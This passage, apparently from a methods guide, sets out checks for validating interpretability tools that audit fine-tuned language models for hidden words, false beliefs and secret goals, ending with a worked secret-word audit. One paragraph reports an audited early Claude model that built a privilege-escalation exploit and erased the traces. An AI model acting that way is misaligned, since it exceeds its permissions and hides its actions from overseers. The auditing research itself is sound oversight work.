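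Randomising the network's layers changed the plain gradient maps. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input still showed a recognisable bird with several blocks of layers randomised, so anyone judging by eye would have thought the explanation was intact, although the signed values no longer correlated with the original ones.

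Later work limits what these tests can prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that whether a method passes depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed on tasks built so that only one of several objects determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising the upper layers leaves some properties of the activations nearly unchanged, so a faithful map should still partly resemble the original. A noisy method can score well simply because its noise changes.

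Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models (a family of open language models) and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described each latent, and a second task measured how well the description identified the tokens that activate it. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe. The models did differ on one measure, the variety of tokens that a latent responded to, which was wider in later layers of the trained models but stayed at one or a few tokens in the random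 ones.

A readable label can therefore describe the text without describing anything the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports similarly high scores on a GPT-2 with random weights, but SAEs trained on that model from different seeds did not find the same latents. The paper proposes agreement between seeds as an extra check.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. Its best controls scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). But the control that came closest was only partly random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine with the random starting point stayed at least 0.8. A direction could therefore become $0.8r+0.6t$, with $r$ random and $t$ useful. Its cosine with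 $t$ would be 0.6, whereas two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the dictionaries.

### When a lead is enough

For some purposes, a tool that suggests useful leads needs no validation, because the evidence comes from elsewhere. Suppose an NLA suggests "leaf", and someone who hasn't seen the suggestion reads the model's hints and also guesses "leaf". The evidence is in the hints, and it would be just as good if the suggestion had been picked at random from a dictionary. The tool's accuracy then affects only how long it takes to reach a correct finding. If a fraction $p$ of leads are right and each takes time $c$ to follow up, a correct finding takes $c/p$ on average. At a hit rate of 2% and ten minutes per lead,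 that is about eight hours.

The argument fails when the reading itself is used as evidence. An auditor who reports that a model is clean because the tool found nothing is relying on the tool's sensitivity. The argument also fails when a claim gets no independent follow-up. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an audit of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model had built an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the traces. NLA descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. The transcript can confirm the exploit and the clean-up, but the evidence for the motive comes partly from the descriptions.

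A lead needs only a follow-up that could fail. A reading used as evidence needs the checks below, in addition to any follow-up.

### The checks in order of cost

In this table, "published" means at least one study has used the check in much the same way. "Inferred" means the check follows from the algebra or from results on other tools and still needs testing. Most checks have no agreed cut-off, so the auditor should choose one before looking at the reading.

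| Check | Cost | Passing result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and component along the mean | Seconds | The difference is well above numerical noise, and both values are ordinary or the tool does not depend on them | Length published for SAEs; the rest inferred |
| Vector of zeros | Seconds | No output, or output unlike the reading | Published for SAEs |
| Random vectors | Minutes | The finding is rare among them | Published for steering; inferred for readings |
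| Negated vector | Minutes | The finding disappears | Inferred |
| Several scales | Minutes | The response grows in proportion to the input | Published for injected concepts; inferred for differences |
| Sums of vectors | Minutes | The reading of a sum matches the combined readings | Published for word analogies; inferred for differences between models |
| Blinded grading with a noise floor | Hours | The score exceeds the floor for the whole search | Published |
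| Causal effect of the reconstruction | Hours | The effect is close to the original's and well above a random vector's | Published |
| Random weight change | Hours | The finding is absent | Inferred |
| Unrelated fine-tunes and second seeds | Days, unless suitable models are public | The finding is absent from the unrelated models and present with a second seed | Published |
| Fine-tuning on altered data | Days | The finding changes with the data | Inferred from tests with shuffled labels |

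### Measuring the input

Collect a few thousand ordinary activations $h$ at the layer and token position in question, and compute their average $m$. With $\hat m=m/\|m\|$ and $s$ for the standard deviation of $\hat m^\top h$, the two measurements are

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\mathrm{median}\,\|h\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\hat m^\top\delta-\|m\|}{s}.$$

The first check is the relative length of the difference, $\delta$. Mayne and colleagues found that the length of their corrigibility vector fell outside the range for 200,000 tokens of ordinary text. Running the original model twice at different numerical precisions also shows how long a meaningless difference would be. If $\delta$ is no longer than that, there is nothing to interpret.

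The second measurement shows how far the vector's shared component is from its ordinary size. If $\|m\|=80$, $s=5$ and $\delta$ has a component of 1 along the mean, the result is about −16. Nearly every difference vector will fail badly. A vector that fails can still be readable, but a tool that relies on the mean should receive the two activations separately instead of their difference. An activation from a fine-tuned model should pass, and if it doesn't, fine-tuning has changed the model a lot.

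A vector can pass both checks and still be unusual in some other direction. For example, adding $m$ to a short difference vector gives a vector that passes both, whatever the difference contains.

### Feeding the tool inputs with known answers

#### Zeros

Running a tool on a vector of zeros reveals output that comes from the tool's constants. Verbalizers that rescale their input have no defined output for a zero vector, so the auditor needs a substitute test. With an activation oracle, the auditor can leave the placeholder's own activation unchanged and ask the usual question. With an NLA, the nearest equivalent is to use the model's average activation. A tool can pass this check and still get signs wrong, as gradient pursuit does.

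#### Random vectors

Random vectors show what the tool returns for an input of the right size with no particular meaning. They should vary in the same directions as real activations. Korznikov and colleagues generated random dictionary directions in this way, from a covariance matrix estimated on 100,000 tokens. To adapt the recipe to a difference, compute the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations and draw

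$$u\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma),\qquad v=\|\delta\|\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}.$$

The difference between two unrelated activations has covariance $2\Sigma$, so these random vectors vary most in the same directions as such differences. If $k$ of $N$ random vectors produce the finding at least as strongly as $\delta$, the probability of a result this strong by chance is about $(1+k)/(1+N)$. With 99 vectors, this probability can be as low as 1%. The random vectors don't come from fine-tuning, so this check can't rule out that the finding reflects something all fine-tuning runs have in common.

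#### The negated vector

If "leaf" appears for both $\delta$ and $-\delta$, it can't be something that $\delta$ adds. For an SAE the reason is exact. Suppose a latent has encoder direction $w$, bias $b$ and threshold $\theta$, and is active on both inputs:

$$w^\top\delta+b>\theta\quad\text{and}\quad -w^\top\delta+b>\theta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad b>\theta.$$

A latent that is active on both $\delta$ and $-\delta$ would also be active on a vector of zeros, so its presence on both lists is no evidence about $\delta$. A tool that returns nonsense for $-\delta$ has not failed the check, because the reverse of a meaningful direction may not mean anything. The check also misses an opposed latent that stands in for a negative coefficient, because that latent disappears when the vector changes sign, just as a real one would.

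#### Scales

Multiplying $\delta$ by several factors separates its contribution from any constant the tool adds. If an SAE latent scores 82 on $\delta$ and 100 on $10\delta$, the contribution of $\delta$ is $(100-82)/9=2$, and the other 80 is bias. This works only if the latent is active at both scales. It doesn't work on the logit lens, activation oracles or NLAs, because their output doesn't depend on the length of the input vector. For those tools, one can add $\alpha\delta$ to an ordinary activation and increase $\alpha$ until the finding appears. The size of $\alpha\delta$ at that point is a rough detection limit, which can be compared with the difference's natural size.

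#### Sums

For two vectors $a$ and $b$, compute

$$T(a)+T(b)-T(a+b)-T(0).$$

This is zero for any tool that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. Any nonzero value comes from thresholds, normalisation or other nonlinearities in the tool, and shows how far a reading of $\delta$ can differ from the change between two readings. Tools that produce descriptions in words need a looser check, that the description of a sum should mention both ingredients. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this for NLAs with word analogies, using combinations that kept the shared mean. A closer test for an audit would add the differences from a "leaf" model and a "moon" model, rescaled to equal length, and count how often both words appear in the description. A tool can pass this check perfectly and still assign the wrong meaning to every direction.

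### Grading the finding

Someone who knows the answer can find it in almost any list of tokens. The usual remedy is to have one person or model propose a hypothesis from the reading alone, and another, who knows the answer, score it. Szablewski and colleagues did this for oracles and steering, but not for their lens scores. They also gave the model's unsteered answers to a blinded investigator. Some of the submarine models were identifiable from those answers, so the researchers excluded them from the main comparison. Without this check, an auditor might credit a tool with finding something that was already obvious from the unsteered answers.

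The noise floor should be the best result from a control search that covers every layer, position and scale the real search did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. A Patchscope that produces 150 readings of one model has the same problem. If each reading has a 2% chance of a spurious match, the chance of at least one is 95%.

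Cross-applied judges, as in the submarine and Italian-food comparison, give a floor with almost no extra work. They miss any mistake that the proposer and the judge share, such as treating a vague description as specific.

### Testing the causal effect

If a reading contains what matters in a vector, a vector rebuilt from it should affect the model in the same way. With $E$ for the size of the effect on behaviour, $\hat\delta$ for the rebuilt vector and $v$ for a random vector of the same length, the share recovered is

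$$\frac{E(\hat\delta)-E(v)}{E(\delta)-E(v)}.$$

A share near 1 means the reading kept what made the vector work, and a share near 0 means the reading lost it. The formula is meaningless when $\delta$ has no effect, so the auditor should first check that it has one.

This test needs care with verbalizers. An NLA's reconstructor can turn a description into a vector, but a description containing "leaf" will probably produce a vector that promotes leaves, whether or not $\delta$ does. The test should therefore add $\delta$ itself and check whether that makes the model talk about leaves.

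*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns more generally that a successful intervention may identify one way of producing a behaviour but not the way the model normally uses, because networks often have several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. The high editing scores of partly random dictionaries support this warning.

### Controls that need another model

Of these controls, a random weight change takes the least work. The researcher adds noise to the original model's weights, matching the size of the real change in each matrix (and its rank, if it was low), then computes activation differences and repeats the whole reading. Any finding that still appears comes from the tool or the prompts. The control is easy to pass because trained updates line up with the model's inputs in a way that noise doesn't.

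Comparing the tool's output on a model with its output on unrelated fine-tunes is a harder test. The fine-tunes should come from the same original model and use a similar training method and data format, so that mainly the content differs. This comparison showed that "book" was a word the NLA tends to produce, not a secret. An auditor who compares only Taboo models would still miss a phrase such as "giving hints", because it is true of all of them.

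An auditor can test whether a finding depends on chance by repeating the fine-tuning run or retraining the tool with a second seed. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the cake models of Szablewski and colleagues, but tools can be less stable. Bazzani and Mossing set aside one of their tests for comparing versions of an NLA because its results varied too much between training seeds. Scoring can also be noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran the metrics of a standard SAE benchmark on a fixed SAE and applied two other reliability tests. Chanin advises against using two of the metrics.

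The most informative control probably takes the most work. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled labels while keeping the images, and an auditor with the fine-tuning data could do something similar. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the auditor would train a second copy on the same documents with the facts corrected. If the tool still outputs "cake baking" for the second copy, it has detected the topic of the documents. A reading is evidence about the false beliefs only if it differs between the two copies.

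### Extra checks for verbalizers

Verbalizers write fluent text about anything, so they need checks that other tools don't.

#### Information beyond the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether descriptions of activations reveal more than the input text does. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a trained verbalizer for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and the same model also scored 64% when it read the text instead. Patchscopes scored 38%.

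A verbalizer can also answer from its own knowledge instead of from the activations. Li and colleagues taught a verbalizer invented facts about invented people, then gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. In 45% of cases, it still named the favourite food it had been taught. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these matches could be luck, but probably not most of them.

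Bazzani and Mossing report a more favourable case. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the historical period of a book, the native language of an essay's writer, and the age group of a blogger. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. However, the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions contained information that Qwen had encoded but couldn't report, but a stronger model could find that information in the text. A text-only baseline should therefore use the strongest model available.

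Activation differences between two models on a neutral prompt partly avoid this problem, since the prompt doesn't contain the secret. The baseline for comparison is then a reader who sees the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also suggests giving an oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checking whether its answers change. The equivalent check for model differences is to run the same prompt through two different fine-tunes and see whether the oracle's answers change.

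#### Confabulation

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) split NLA descriptions into separate claims and checked each against the text that produced the activation. For four publicly released NLAs, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Yet a judge who saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

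One example suggests how a description can support good reconstruction and still make false claims. The text gave a musician's real surname as Grizzell, and the description contained "Gellell" and "Ellzell", which are both wrong but seem to preserve part of the right name. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, confabulation and writing defects rose together with the fraction of variance explained. A good reconstruction score therefore does not ensure that the individual claims are true.

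These rates need careful interpretation, because a correct guess about what the model will write next would count as unsupported, and so would a true statement about a hidden goal. When the object described is a difference between models, every true claim about the secret would count as unsupported on a neutral prompt. Mismatched descriptions are still useful, though. Lek and colleagues compared each description with one from a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". An auditor can likewise check whether a description fits its own model better than it fits a similar one.

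#### Sensitivity

A verbalizer's failure to mention a concept is evidence that the concept is absent only if the verbalizer usually names it when it is present. To measure this, Bazzani and Mossing built steering vectors for 58 concepts, added them to Qwen3-8B at layer 12 at several strengths, and checked whether an NLA named the concept. The NLA had been trained on layer 24, but it did better on activations from layer 12 or 18. It also found six Taboo secrets more reliably in earlier layers. Using the tool outside its training data helped in both cases, although the injected concept was presumably clearest near the layer where it was added.

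A short period of extra training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but they also mentioned injected concepts less often. This may be because an injected concept has no support in the text, so a verbalizer that learns to stay close to the text learns to leave it out. Sensitivity and confabulation should therefore be measured on the same version of the tool.

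Averaging also affects a tool's sensitivity, so sensitivity measured at one token position is a poor guide to how the tool will do on an average over many. The NLA found Taboo secrets less often as the researchers averaged over more positions, because the word was readable mainly at the start of the answer. Signs that the model was inventing facts became easier to find with more averaging, up to the length of the invented passage.

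#### Confidence

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of estimating confidence and found no useful signal in the number an oracle writes when asked how confident it is. Scoring each candidate answer directly worked best when an auditor could list the possible answers. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure was how often twenty samples agreed, after tuning on five known secret words. But agreement can't reveal a habitual answer like "book", because a verbalizer will repeat it reliably.

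Agreement between different verbalizers might be more convincing, as long as they don't share biases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an oracle and an NLA applied to the same activation shared only a minority of their concepts. Disagreement is normal, so a specific word that both produce would be notable.

### A secret word, worked through

An auditor has a fine-tuned model, the original model, and an NLA fit on the original. The auditor suspects that the fine-tuned model is hiding a word, and uses the NLA to generate twenty descriptions of an activation difference taken from the system prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

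The difference is 6% as long as a typical activation, against 0.2% for numerical noise, so it is real but small. It has almost no component along the mean. The NLA will hide both facts, so the auditor writes them down. Two words stand out in the descriptions, and the cheap controls separate them:

| Input to the NLA | "Leaf" | "Book" |
|---|---|---|
| The difference | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The negated difference | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
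| 100 random vectors, described once each | 1 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| 19 unrelated fine-tunes, described 20 times each | 8 of 380 | 140 of 380 |

"Book" is clearly a habit. The evidence for "leaf", 45% against 2%, is weaker than it looks because all twenty descriptions concern one vector, and other user prompts would give the same vector. The fair comparison is between models. None of the 19 others reached nine mentions of "leaf", so the audited model ranks first out of 20, which has a 5% probability by chance.

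The auditor also chose "leaf" after seeing the descriptions, so the auditor repeats the whole search on the 19 unrelated models, none of which has a secret, and finds an equally distinctive word for three of them. If the search finds such a word for 60% of models that do have a secret, then finding one is $0.60/(3/19)=3.8$ times as likely when there is a secret as when there isn't. If one model in ten has a secret, the probability that this one does rises from 10% to about 30%, so "leaf" is a very good lead to investigate but fairly weak evidence that the model has a secret.

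Next, the auditor adds the difference to the original model's activations and asks it for hints about a word. A reader who knows nothing about the audit guesses the word from a list of twenty, and picks "leaf" for 40% of the hints. The figure is 5% with random vectors of the same length and 4% with differences from the unrelated fine-tunes. Finally, the reader sees hints from the audited model with no intervention, and picks "leaf" for 85% of them. The auditor can now report the word, citing the steering and the hints as evidence and mentioning the NLA only as what first suggested it.
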